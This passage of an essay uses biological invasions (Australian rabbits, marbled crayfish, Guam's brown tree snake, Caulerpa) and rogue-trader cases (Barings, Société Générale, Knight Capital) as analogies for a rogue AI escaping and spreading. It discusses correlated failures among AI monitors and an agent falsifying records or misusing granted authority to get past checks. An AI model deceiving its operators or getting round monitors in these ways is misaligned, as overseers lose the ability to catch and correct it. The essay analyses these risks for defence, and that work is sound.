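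If an observer in 1858 had assumed that every importation of rabbits had the same chance of starting an invasion, 90 failures would have been good evidence that the chance was below about 3%. At 3.3%, 90 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. But this reasoning works only if the next rabbits resemble the earlier ones. A record of AI models that escaped and did little harm would be limited evidence for the same reason, because the next model might be much better at surviving after it escapes.

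This invasion was obvious long before there was an effective response to it. Austin told a newspaper in 1865 that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* notes that large fences failed. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, someone suggested using the myxoma virus against rabbits in 1918, but it did not spread widely among them until December 1950, 91 years after Austin's shipment. Rabbits still affect 322 threatened species and cost Australian agriculture more than A$200 million a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

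### One crayfish and its clones

The marbled crayfish does not need a mate, so a single animal can found a population. It first appeared in Germany in 1995, when a hobbyist bought a crayfish of a Florida species. For reasons biologists do not fully understand, the line began producing daughters from unfertilised eggs, each a clone of her mother. The owner could not keep them all and took some to pet shops. Wolfgang Stein, a neuroscientist who helped to sequence the marbled crayfish's genome, told National Geographic that one animal had founded the whole species.

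The marbled crayfish reached Madagascar around 2005, according to *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*. People noticed it fairly quickly, since *Invasion of the clones* dates its appearance in the island's food markets to 2007. Over the next ten years its range grew from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 square kilometres, doubling about every 18 months, and the population reached millions.

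A comparison of 11 marbled crayfish from Germany and Madagascar found only 416 single-letter differences in their DNA. The species lives in lakes, rice fields and coastal swamps, although biologists usually expect a species with so little genetic variation to adapt poorly. Identical copies of a rogue AI might likewise cope with very different computer systems. They would also share any weakness that defenders found, just as one disease could threaten all the crayfish.

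The marbled crayfish's damage is harder to judge than its spread. It lives in or near the habitats of seven crayfish species found only in Madagascar, and biologists worry about its effect on them. But people there increasingly eat it for protein, according to *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin*.

### A snake that nobody suspected

The brown tree snake reached Guam, a Pacific island of 541 square kilometres, soon after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in salvaged military equipment. The island's population began with at most ten snakes, and possibly with a single pregnant female, according to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*.

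Osborne, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic structural variation rescues a classic biological invader from a population bottleneck*, examined nine of the snakes for signs of inbreeding. On average, about half of each snake's genome lay in long stretches where the copies from its two parents were nearly identical. The team also found almost 19,000 larger genetic differences between the snakes, mostly inserted or deleted pieces of DNA, and proposed that this variation rescued the population from the effects of inbreeding. The results don't show that the population would have failed without it.

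By the 1960s, birds had vanished from the southern third of Guam. Biologists suspected pesticides or an introduced disease, according to *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997). The island's wildlife agency hired a bird pathologist, Julie Savidge, to find the disease. She found none and concluded that the brown tree snake was responsible. When she presented this conclusion in 1983, more than 30 years after the snake arrived, some ornithologists doubted that a snake could do so much damage.

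People rarely saw the snake because it hunts in trees at night, but at its peak there were about 100 snakes per hectare, roughly four for every bird the forest could have held. The birds disappeared from south to north, matching the snake's spread, and similar islands nearby without the snake kept their birds.

Guam lost ten of its 12 forest bird species to the snakes, and the other two became rare. The snakes have also caused a power cut about every other day, and their bites have put at least ten infants on life support. Some of the *Myxococcus* cheats died out once they had displaced the cooperators they depended on. The snakes survived when native prey ran short because they could eat introduced lizards and rodents. By the mid-1990s their numbers had settled at about half their peak.

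Most of the response time on Guam went to identifying the species responsible. A rogue AI could similarly gain time if its damage looked like ordinary software faults or the work of human criminals.

### One alga, two responses

The tropical alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* lets us compare a slow response with a fast one. It entered the Mediterranean in 1984 and first grew just below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco, which had displayed it in aquariums, according to *Introduction of the tropical alga Caulerpa taxifolia and its invasion* (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991). It can grow three centimetres a day in summer and multiplies from broken fragments, according to the IUCN, an international conservation body. The first patch covered one square metre. The alga covered three hectares by 1990 and about 131 square kilometres in six countries by the end of 2000.

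Divers found the alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* in a lagoon at Carlsbad, California, on 12 June 2000. The US government had listed it as a noxious weed the year before because of its record in the Mediterranean. Awareness of that threat made it much easier to agree on eradication, according to Anderson's *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (2005). Treatment began within 17 days, according to the *Species Regional Summary* in NEMESIS, a database of introduced marine species. Workers laid plastic sheets over the alga and injected chlorine bleach underneath. Press coverage led to the discovery of a second infestation about 75 miles to the north, as Woodfield reports in *Noxious Seaweed Found in Southern California Coastal Waters*.

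The alga covered at most about 1,200 square metres of the Carlsbad lagoon, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 131 square kilometres it covered in the Mediterranean. Direct control at the two sites cost more than $3.7 million, or about $3,000 per square metre of the lagoon infestation, and officials declared the alga eradicated in 2006. Even at a tenth of that price, clearing the Mediterranean infestation would have cost about $40 billion.

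A lagoon is easier to treat than an open coast, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a fast response. The slow response also did not lead to permanent takeover everywhere. According to NEMESIS, the alga declined along the Ligurian coast of Italy between 2008 and 2013. But speed probably mattered a great deal, and California could act quickly because it had learned from losses elsewhere. People would have that advantage against a rogue AI only if they had already learned from lesser incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

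### Repeated arrivals and inexperienced natives

Propagule pressure is ecologists' term for the number of times a species is introduced and the number of individuals in each introduction. A larger group is less likely to die out by bad luck, and repeated introductions give a species more chances to arrive at a good time and place. For example, people released foxes in Australia at least five times between 1845 and 1873, according to *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes*. The foxes became established in the 1870s and then spread across the continent. More introductions also make it more likely that one will bring the right type of animal, as with Austin's rabbits.

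Defenders can reduce propagule pressure. Seven of the eight brown tree snakes recorded in Hawaii by 2007 arrived before American officials began a control programme on Guam in 1994. This suggests that the programme helped, but eight snakes are too few to be sure, and there is no measure of how hard people looked for them. The equivalent pressure for AI is the number of escapes, which better sandboxes would reduce.

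A second driver is native species' inexperience with a new kind of enemy. Before people came, animals could reach Guam only by flying or by drifting on vegetation, so its birds had not evolved alongside large tree-climbing snakes. Osborne and colleagues describe the snake's prey as naive. But inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because Rodda and colleagues report that introduced birds declined too. They also point out that the snake was so common that it did not have to be an exceptional hunter.

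Human institutions are similarly inexperienced. Their security teams have practised mostly against human attackers, who cannot copy themselves. But unlike Guam's birds, institutions can prepare, as Californian officials did.

### How many newcomers succeed?

In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter summarised the odds in what ecologists call the tens rule. About one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those becomes established, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, so 1,000 imported species would produce one pest on average. But Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" loosely, for anything from 5% to 20%. At 5% for every step, 1,000 species would produce about 0.1 pests, and at 20% they would produce eight.

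Introduced vertebrates spread much more often than the rule predicts. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer studied freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread. So about 25% of the introduced species spread, compared with the 1% expected if each step succeeded one time in ten. One likely reason is that people often release vertebrates deliberately and repeatedly.

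These rates count species rather than introductions. The rabbit counts as one success in Australia, even though more than 90 importations came before the one that spread. Anyone who applies such a success rate to AI would therefore have to decide whether it is per model or per escape.

Global totals are closer to the tens rule. In its 2023 assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 species that people had established outside their native ranges. More than 3,500 of them, or about 9%, had documented harmful effects. These harmful species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019.

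### Do powerful newcomers usually coexist?

According to one forum argument, invasion is the wrong model for AI because most species that meet end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because both species benefit, as the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys make rodents easier for the wolves to catch. People protect bees for their pollination, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. A misaligned AI would have the same options. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy humanity, but also easier to cooperate with people or avoid them, so on this view there is no reason to expect a larger share of encounters to end in catastrophe.

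The IPBES figures give this some support, since most established introduced species have no documented harmful effects. But a count of coexisting species leaves out those that died out after coming into contact with others. It also includes a vast number of pairs that barely affect each other, whereas people worry about an AI that would compete for computers, energy and control.

The claim about ability doesn't follow either. Suppose an AI needs 10 units of resources to avoid a rival and 100 to destroy it. If new abilities reduce these amounts to 5 and 1, both options need fewer resources, but destruction is now the better choice. New abilities could just as well make avoidance the better choice, so the argument needs evidence about the relative resources required.

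It also sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophe. It treats the relationship between people and mosquitoes as non-catastrophic because mosquitoes survive as a group, even though people kill enormous numbers of them. Few people would accept an AI that treated humans the same way.

Finally, an invader can greatly harm species it never interacts with. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* describes a type of forest in the Mariana Islands where birds are the main seed dispersers for around 70% of about 45 native tree species. By killing the birds on Guam, the invasive snake removed these trees' main means of spreading seeds. The forum argument includes the point that an indifferent AI could do harm as a side effect. People depend on power grids, food supplies and one another, so an AI that damaged any of these could do them great harm without treating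 them as rivals.

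## Do diverse communities keep invaders out, and would diverse AI systems?

Islands such as Guam have fewer native species than continents, and in 1958 the English ecologist Charles Elton argued that this makes them easier to invade. He thought the same was true of fields planted with a single crop. Ecologists call his idea the diversity–invasibility hypothesis. Biotic resistance is the reduction in a newcomer's success caused by the species already there. LeCun's argument for AI police relies on a similar idea, since he expects many independent groups to build capable systems.

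A community with more species could resist invaders better for three reasons. Its species together use up more of the food, light and space. They also leave fewer roles open, such as hunting in trees at night. And a larger set of species is more likely to include one that can outcompete the invader by itself, which ecologists call the sampling effect. If one species in a pool of ten is the strong competitor, a random group of two includes it 20% of the time and a random group of five 50%. Resistance would then rise with diversity even though that one species provided all of it.

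### Small plots and whole regions

Experiments on small plots mostly support Elton. In 2002 Kennedy and colleagues reported that fewer invading plants became established in experimental grassland plots with more species, and that fewer of the established invaders grew large. Invaders in the diverse plots had more neighbours close by, from more species.

But resistance is usually partial. Levine and colleagues pooled experiments on plant invasions in 2004 and found that residents slowed invaders but rarely repelled them. Suppose residents cut an invader's R from 3 to 1.5. A single founder's chance of starting a surviving line, 1 − 1/R, then falls from 67% to 33%, and a thousandfold increase takes about 17 generations instead of just over 6. The delay helps if somebody uses the extra time to remove the invader, which otherwise still spreads.

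Bacteria follow a similar pattern. In *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes*, Ye, Shalev and Ratzke (2025) tracked bacteria as they spread into territory that other bacteria occupied. The invaders advanced steadily or in pulses, and stopped completely only when resistance was strong.

Surveys of large areas seem to contradict Elton. In 2003 Stohlgren and colleagues found that the parts of the United States with more native plant species also had more introduced ones. Fridley and colleagues reviewed the conflicting evidence in 2007 and concluded that the relationship tends to be negative in small plots and positive across large regions.

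Both patterns can be true because good growing conditions help native and introduced species alike. Suppose a dry region has one plot with 4 native and 3 introduced species and another with 6 native and 2 introduced. A fertile region has one plot with 14 native and 9 introduced species and another with 16 native and 8 introduced. Within each region, the plot with more native species has fewer introduced ones, but the fertile region has more of both. In 2020 Beaury and colleagues analysed many plots from across the United States and found that introduced plants were less likely to occur in plots with more native species. This held in every region and type of vegetation they examined, although the strength of the effect varied.

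### Resistance in soil

Microbiologists can change a community's diversity directly. In 2012, van Elsas and colleagues diluted soil samples to remove rare species, then let the remaining microbes regrow. A disease-causing strain of *Escherichia coli* survived better in soil with fewer species.

But dilution also changes the mix of species. *Microbial Diversity and Structure Are Drivers of the Biological Barrier Effect* describes a similar experiment with *Listeria*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. In the soil diluted 10,000-fold, one major group of bacteria disappeared, another became scarcer and two others became more common. Any change in resistance could have come from these shifts as well as from the number of species.

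In later work, *Listeria* persisted in one soil that had been through cycles of freezing and thawing, even though the soil's microbes were still diverse. *Habitat Disturbances Modulate the Barrier Effect of Resident Soil Microbiota* concludes that which species are present may matter more than how many. Resistance also depends on the invader. In *Idiosyncratic invasion trajectories of human bacterial pathogens facing temperature disturbances*, Ascensio-Schultz, Barbier and colleagues (2024) found that soil resisted *Klebsiella*, which can cause pneumonia, best where microbial diversity was highest, but *Listeria* responded differently to the same temperature disturbances.

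### How gut bacteria starve an invader

The clearest account of how diversity protects a community comes from the human gut. In *Microbiome diversity protects against pathogens by nutrient blocking*, Spragge, Bakkeren and colleagues (2023) tested 100 strains of gut bacteria against *Klebsiella* and *Salmonella*. In a harder test of the ten most protective harmless strains, most gave no detectable protection alone, but all ten together cut the final number of *Klebsiella* more than a thousandfold and of *Salmonella* about a hundredfold. The ten least protective strains gave little or no protection even as a group.

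Resistance depended heavily on a harmless strain of *E. coli*, a close relative of both pathogens. Without it, adding more species helped little or not at all. But *E. coli* did little on its own, and among communities that contained it, resistance kept rising as the number of species grew, so the sampling effect alone doesn't seem to explain the result. *E. coli* could eat many of the nutrients the pathogens needed, and the other species had to eat the rest.

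The team confirmed this with galactitol, a sugar alcohol that both pathogens can use. Of the ten protective species, only *E. coli* can use it. They deleted the genes that *E. coli* needs to absorb galactitol, then added galactitol to the culture. The community lost its resistance, although it still had ten species. Resistance returned if *E. coli* could absorb the galactitol or if the *Salmonella* could not.

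Resistance therefore depended on how far the residents' diet overlapped with the invader's. Diversity helped because adding species usually increased that overlap. Spragge and colleagues used the overlap to predict, from genomes alone, which groups of five species would hold back an antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* from a patient. The groups they expected to do well cut its numbers about 100 times as much as those they expected to do badly, though every group had five species and included the harmless *E. coli*.

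In mice raised without any bacteria, communities of 50 species also suppressed the pathogens better than communities of ten. The same protection required more species in mice than in test tubes, probably because a gut has more varied places to live. A natural human gut has far more than 50 species, and nobody knows whether adding species still increases protection at that level.

### When diverse communities are easier to invade

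More diverse communities are also sometimes easier to invade. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) made 17 communities, each from a pool of 20 bacterial species, and let them settle for six days, by which time most species had died out. The team then added a new species to each community, repeating this with seven to nine different invaders. Invasions succeeded 3% of the time in communities with two to five surviving species and 13% of the time in those with six to nine.

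The more diverse communities were often unstable. In eight of the 17, the numbers of each species kept rising and falling, and these communities had about twice as many species as the stable ones. Invaders succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts against fluctuating communities and 1 of 60 against stable ones. Nine successes are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a standard ecological model gave the same pattern. In that model, the number of species i changes at the rate

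dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(1 − Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ) + D,

where αᵢⱼ is how strongly species j holds back species i, and D is a small steady supply of new arrivals. A rare invader grows if the total pressure from the residents, ΣαN, is below 1. If ten residents each have an abundance of 0.2 and an α of 0.4, the pressure is 0.8 and the invader grows. At an α of 0.6 it is 1.2, and the invader declines. When residents' numbers fluctuate, the pressure can fall below 1 for a while and let an invader in.

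The model also predicted that a larger starting pool of species and stronger competition would keep more invaders out, and this held in further experiments. With few nutrients, which made competition weak, 85% of invasions succeeded against communities from pools of 12 species and 56% against those from pools of 20. With plenty of nutrients, the bacteria altered their surroundings more and competed harder, and only 7% of invasions succeeded against communities from pools of 20.

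So diversity helps to keep invaders out when it comes from a large original pool of species, but when it comes from weak competition, a newcomer can get in as easily as the residents did. The best predictor of invaders' success was the share of the original pool that had survived, with a correlation of 0.77.

Communities with strong competition were harder to invade, but they changed more when an invader did get in. Successful invasions changed 53% of the species composition where competition was strong and 39% where it was weak.

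How fast an invader grew alone was also a poor predictor of whether it would succeed. The fastest-growing species, a *Bacillus*, succeeded in 2 of 37 attempts, while a *Pseudomonas* with typical growth succeeded in 16 of 35. R depends on the surroundings as well as the invader, so a test of how fast a rogue AI can copy itself in an empty network may not predict much about how it would do in an occupied one.

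### Filling the roles a rogue AI could use

A rogue AI that wanted money and computers might get them by doing paid work. If well-behaved AI systems already did that work cheaply, the rogue would earn less. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, list this as one of several possible defences and call it occupying economic niches. They add that the occupying systems should be hard to draw into collusion, since having systems that joined the rogue would be worse than having none in those niches.

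They also raise several objections to the idea. Companies already try to fill every profitable role, so a deliberate safety effort may add little. Law-abiding systems cannot compete for the profits of theft, and a rogue AI could break into data centres, rob bank accounts or pay people through the dark web. It might also need so little money and computing power that no amount of competition would stop it.

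In the galactitol experiment, one nutrient that the residents could not use was enough to undo the whole community's protection. Stolen computing power could undo the protection from diverse AI systems in the same way, so the objection about theft could be serious. But bacteria can keep a nutrient from an invader only by eating it, while the owners of computers and bank accounts can keep a rogue AI out by closing security holes, without any AI system having to use those resources. Some programs written to fight computer worms do occupy vulnerable machines, but they usually do so by breaking in, as worms do.

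The objection about a small footprint is harder to answer. Depriving an invader of resources works only if it has to grow before it can do much harm. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" is that all other defences fail if an attacker can win in one domain and that is enough for a takeover. This is nearly true by definition, so the dispute is over whether such a domain exists. They suggest that designing an extremely deadly biological weapon might qualify. Competition for jobs would do little to stop an AI that could do that from a few rented computers.

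Barten and Martin call their assessments speculative and rate the balance between attack and defence in economic niches as uncertain. In a comment on their essay, Seth Herd argued that defences like these might work against an AI of roughly human ability but would only delay one that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He thought the delay might last months or years.

### How alike are different AI models?

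Even a large group of AI systems is not a diverse community if they all make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

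Using different companies' models helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. The team's regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9% of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

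Accurate models also agree often because both are right, so measures of similarity have to allow for this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency takes the observed agreement, c_obs, and the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, and calculates

(c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

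If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take account of each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

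Some of this similarity may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even unrelated models would share more errors than random guessing predicts. Test questions also sometimes have the wrong answer marked as correct, and good models that all gave the right answer would then be scored as making the same mistake.

Newer measurements of the correlation between models vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models on judging pairs of answers, found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no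 correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although most of the other models had correlations of about 0.9 with one another.

### What shared mistakes do to a group of defenders

A correlation can be turned into an equivalent number of independent models. If n models have errors of equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the same variance as the average of

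n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were estimating quantities. Thirty answers were therefore worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further models would bring the total above 1.7. Thirty answers from a single model were worth about 1.1.

A group defending against a rogue AI may need only one member to notice it, so the greater danger is that they all miss it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted the questions that all of 15 leading models got wrong. There were 16 in a set of 480 and 6 in a harder set of 200, about 3% in each case. If each model had failed independently on 20% of questions, all 15 would have failed together on about 3 questions in 100 billion. Shared failures were also far more common than the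 average correlation between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model from each company. The exact rate is uncertain with so few cases, and the models were answering exam questions rather than looking for a rogue AI trying to hide, so the results don't show how often different models would miss the same attack.

Similarity to an invader helps in competing with it but could make it harder to detect. The harmless *E. coli* protected the gut by eating what its dangerous relatives ate, without needing to recognise them, whereas an AI monitor has to recognise a rogue. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

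Choosing monitors by how differently they fail should therefore work better than choosing them by brand. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker's errors were no more independent when it came from a different model family. The largest gain, 10 percentage points, came from pairing two models of different sizes from the same family, one that tended to withhold a verdict and one that tended to give one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that leading models and weaker open models shared fewer errors with each other than with models of their own type, although the most independent set of models did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

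Independence also increases false alarms if any one monitor can raise the alarm. Suppose each of 15 monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. Operators would have to investigate 1% of harmless actions if the monitors always flagged the same ones, but 14% if their errors were independent.

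## Rogue traders and one faulty server: single units inside large firms

Denying a rogue AI money and computers does little good if its own operators supply both. Banks let traders commit far more money than they could ever own, and a few traders have used that authority to ruin or badly damage their employers. At one American firm, a single server running old software accidentally did comparable damage in under an hour. An AI agent could likewise do serious damage by misusing access its operators had given it, without copying itself.

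### How one trader broke Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. A futures contract commits someone to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, so it gains or loses value as the market moves. Barings authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying contracts on one and selling the same amount on the other. Gains on one side would offset losses on the other, so a rise or fall in the Japanese market should have had almost no effect on his overall results.

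Instead he bet on which way the market would go, almost from his arrival in 1992, and lost. The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), blamed this hidden trading and serious failures of control at the bank. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study based largely on the report, Leeson kept the losses in an account numbered 88888 and had a consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. He managed both the trading and the back office, which records and settles trades, so nobody independent checked his figures. London believed he made £28.5 million in 1994, but he lost £185 million.

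The table compares his total losses to the bank's capital, which absorbs losses and was about £350 million at the end of 1994.

| Date | Total loss | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | £23 million | 7% |
| Mid-1994 | £116 million | 33% |
| End of 1994 | £208 million | 59% |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million | 236% |
| After closing all positions | £927 million | 265% |

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) suggests that Barings might have survived if it had found the losses at the end of 1994. By then Leeson had sold a large number of options that would make money only if Japan's main share index stayed within a narrow range. An earthquake hit Kobe on 17 January 1995, the index fell, and he began buying futures that would make money if it recovered. He bought about 10,800 contracts on 20 January and held almost 61,000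 by 22 February. According to Davis's *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss* (1995), £547 million of the final loss came in the last three weeks.

Barings had plenty of warning. In August 1994 its internal auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties. A manager assured them that Leeson would, but he kept all four. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange complained that account 88888 was about $116 million short of the required deposit, and the same manager let Leeson draft the reply. Staff in London noticed that his requests for cash were usually for round sums, split exactly in half between clients' trades and the bank's own. The treasurer blamed poor book-keeping, though such a pattern could hardly happen by chance. Managers also did not ask why the bank appeared to be lending clients more than £300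 million against about £31 million of collateral, figures the Chancellor later gave Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

Lord Eatwell, speaking for the opposition in a Lords debate, argued that the collapse required three failures: by Leeson, by Barings' managers and by the Bank of England. These failures were linked, which made them more likely to occur together than three independent ones. The Bank of England relied on explanations from the managers, who relied on figures from Leeson. Rival traders could see his enormous positions in Osaka because the exchange published them every week, but many assumed, as his managers did, that he had balanced them elsewhere. Most of the people who might have stopped him therefore failed to do so because they shared the same false belief.

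### Borrowed money in place of copies

A tumour that starts from one cell has to double about 30 times to reach a billion cells. Leeson did not have to multiply, because Barings sent him £742 million, more than twice its capital. The exchanges then let him control contracts worth far more than his deposits, which is known as leverage. When the bank failed, his futures positions had a face value of about $27 billion, or 44 times its capital of $615 million. An average move of 2.3% against him would have used up that capital.

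A trader who tries to win back his losses can also make them grow exponentially. Davis describes Leeson as doubling his bets, then doubling them again. Suppose a trader bets £1 million on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss until he wins. A win at any point leaves him £1 million ahead. After eight losses in a row he is down £255 million, and a ninth would bring the loss to £511 million, more than Barings' capital. The chance of nine straight losses is only 1 in 512. In the other 511 cases his employer sees a small profit and, if it looks only at results, no sign of danger.

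Leeson's real trades were messier than this example, and he lost money every year. But the example shows why a run of good results is weak evidence that a trader, or an AI agent, is safe. A later rogue trader had a large profit a few weeks before his bank caught him.

### Larger losses that the banks survived

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion through the hidden trades of Jérôme Kerviel. The bank's internal inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), found that his hidden positions stayed below about €135 million until the end of 2006, then reached €28 billion by the end of June 2007 and €49 billion by 18 January 2008. His whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million. Like Leeson, he entered false trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones.

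By the end of 2007 Kerviel had made a profit of about €1.5 billion, which he also had to hide. He then bet that share prices would rise, but they fell. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and closed it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. His earlier profit reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS, lost $2.3 billion in 2011. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), found that he had exceeded his limits and hidden the risk with fictitious deals and late entries, among other methods. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, said the unauthorised trading ran from 1 June to 14 September 2011, the day UBS learned of it, and fined the bank £29.7 million for poor controls. An FSA director said that UBS had failed to question the desk's rising revenue, according to International Business Times' *FSA Imposes £29.7m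 Fine on UBS over Adoboli Rogue Trading Scandal*.

These two banks survived mainly because they were among the largest in Europe and could absorb losses that would have destroyed Barings several times over.

Faster discovery explains less of why Société Générale survived Kerviel's losses while Barings collapsed under Leeson's. Kerviel's unauthorised trading lasted more than two and a half years, about as long as Leeson's. But Société Générale found his last and largest position within three weeks of him starting to build it, while Leeson kept buying for five weeks after the earthquake. The speed mattered because every further 1% fall in the market would have cost Société Générale about €490 million. Luck also played a part, since the bank would have found a large profit if it had caught Kerviel on New Year's Eve.

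Société Générale could also close the position before it announced the fraud on 24 January. Barings could not, because other traders already knew how much Leeson held. He had 49% of the open March contracts on the share index and at least 85% of the main contracts on Japanese government bonds, so closing his positions would have moved prices against him. British banks agreed to provide enough money to restore Barings' capital, but the rescue failed because nobody could cap the losses on contracts still open, according to The Independent's *Bank fails to rescue Barings*. The Dutch bank ING then took Barings over.

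### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. Its router split large orders into small ones and sent them to the market. The old code included a feature that stopped the router once the large order was filled. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* dates the move to 2005.

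Seven years later, a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers, and no colleague checked. When the market opened, that server ran the old code and kept sending small orders after the large ones had been filled. The router sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with another company.

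The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a ten-minute meeting about the problem would have cost around $100 million. The server had no motive and hid nothing, but the losses grew too fast for anyone to take effective action in time. The traders had done their damage before anyone stopped them because they concealed what they were doing.

### Four controls and how insiders get round them

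The inquiries mostly recommended controls that were already standard, and the Reserve Bank of Australia noted that many people would consider the practices Barings neglected quite basic.

Separation of duties means that whoever takes an action cannot also record or approve it. Société Générale, unlike Barings, had this separation. Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to a separate division and was responsible for the first check on his work, yet entered almost 15% of the false trades. The internal inquiry found signs of collusion but left the courts to decide, while three board members had concluded in an earlier report that Kerviel acted alone. Even without collusion, the check was weak, because when the assistant's own department asked him about a discrepancy, he put the question to Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged.

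Position limits cap how much a trader can commit, but a limit on net positions can miss a trade hidden by a fake offsetting one. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts and enters a false sale of 10,000 has a recorded net position of zero and a gross position of 20,000. Kerviel's manager compared the desk's net position with its limit and saw nothing wrong. Barings set no gross limit for Leeson because it thought balanced trades carried little risk.

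Forced leave makes employees hand their work to somebody else for a while. Kerviel had to keep cancelling false trades before anyone asked the other party to confirm them, then replacing them with new ones. A colleague covering for him might well have noticed the false trades. A senior manager spoke to Kerviel four times about his reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanations.

An automatic cut-off stops a system when it passes a preset limit, without waiting for anyone to understand the fault. If losses at Knight built up evenly, a cut-off after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million instead of $460 million. Getting past a cut-off is harder than persuading a manager, though someone who knows the limit can stay just below it.

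In 2014 Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, wrote a guide to insider threats based on past mistakes. They warn organisations that staff may miss warning signs or break security rules, and that insiders may know the safeguards and how to get round them. Kerviel, who fits this description, varied his false trades so that he rarely had to deal with the same checker, and on seven occasions he used forged emails to answer questions. Société Générale failed to follow up 75 warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs*. Yet its checkers had mostly followed their procedures, which seldom required them to look further once Kerviel had explained or cancelled a suspicious trade.

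### An AI agent with a company's authority

If a company lets an AI agent make payments, change software and give instructions to other agents, the harm the agent can do depends on how much authority it has and how fast it can use that authority. Unlike most violent lone attackers, who first have to obtain a weapon, the agent starts with the means to do damage. It can do that damage even if its reproduction number is zero, so preventing it from copying itself would not be enough.

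In some ways an AI agent could be more dangerous than a trader. According to Société Générale's inquiry, keeping up the false trades was probably a major workload for Kerviel. An agent could keep thousands of false records consistent with little effort, and it could act as fast as Knight's router. None of these cases shows what happens when one unit can both deceive like a trader and act as fast as a server.

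The traders' false reports also earned them trust. Barings proposed to pay Leeson a bonus of $720,000 for 1994. If operators gave an AI agent more authority whenever its reported results were good, they would reward false reports in the same way.

Controls designed for people need some changes before they will work on AI. If a second instance of the same model checks the first by reading only the first one's account of its work, it is in the same position as Kerviel's assistant. The equivalent of forced leave is replacing an instance with a fresh one, but the new instance may continue the misconduct if it inherits the old one's notes. Checks work better when they use information that the agent does not supply. For example, Barings could have compared Leeson's reports with the Singapore exchange's own records of account 88888.

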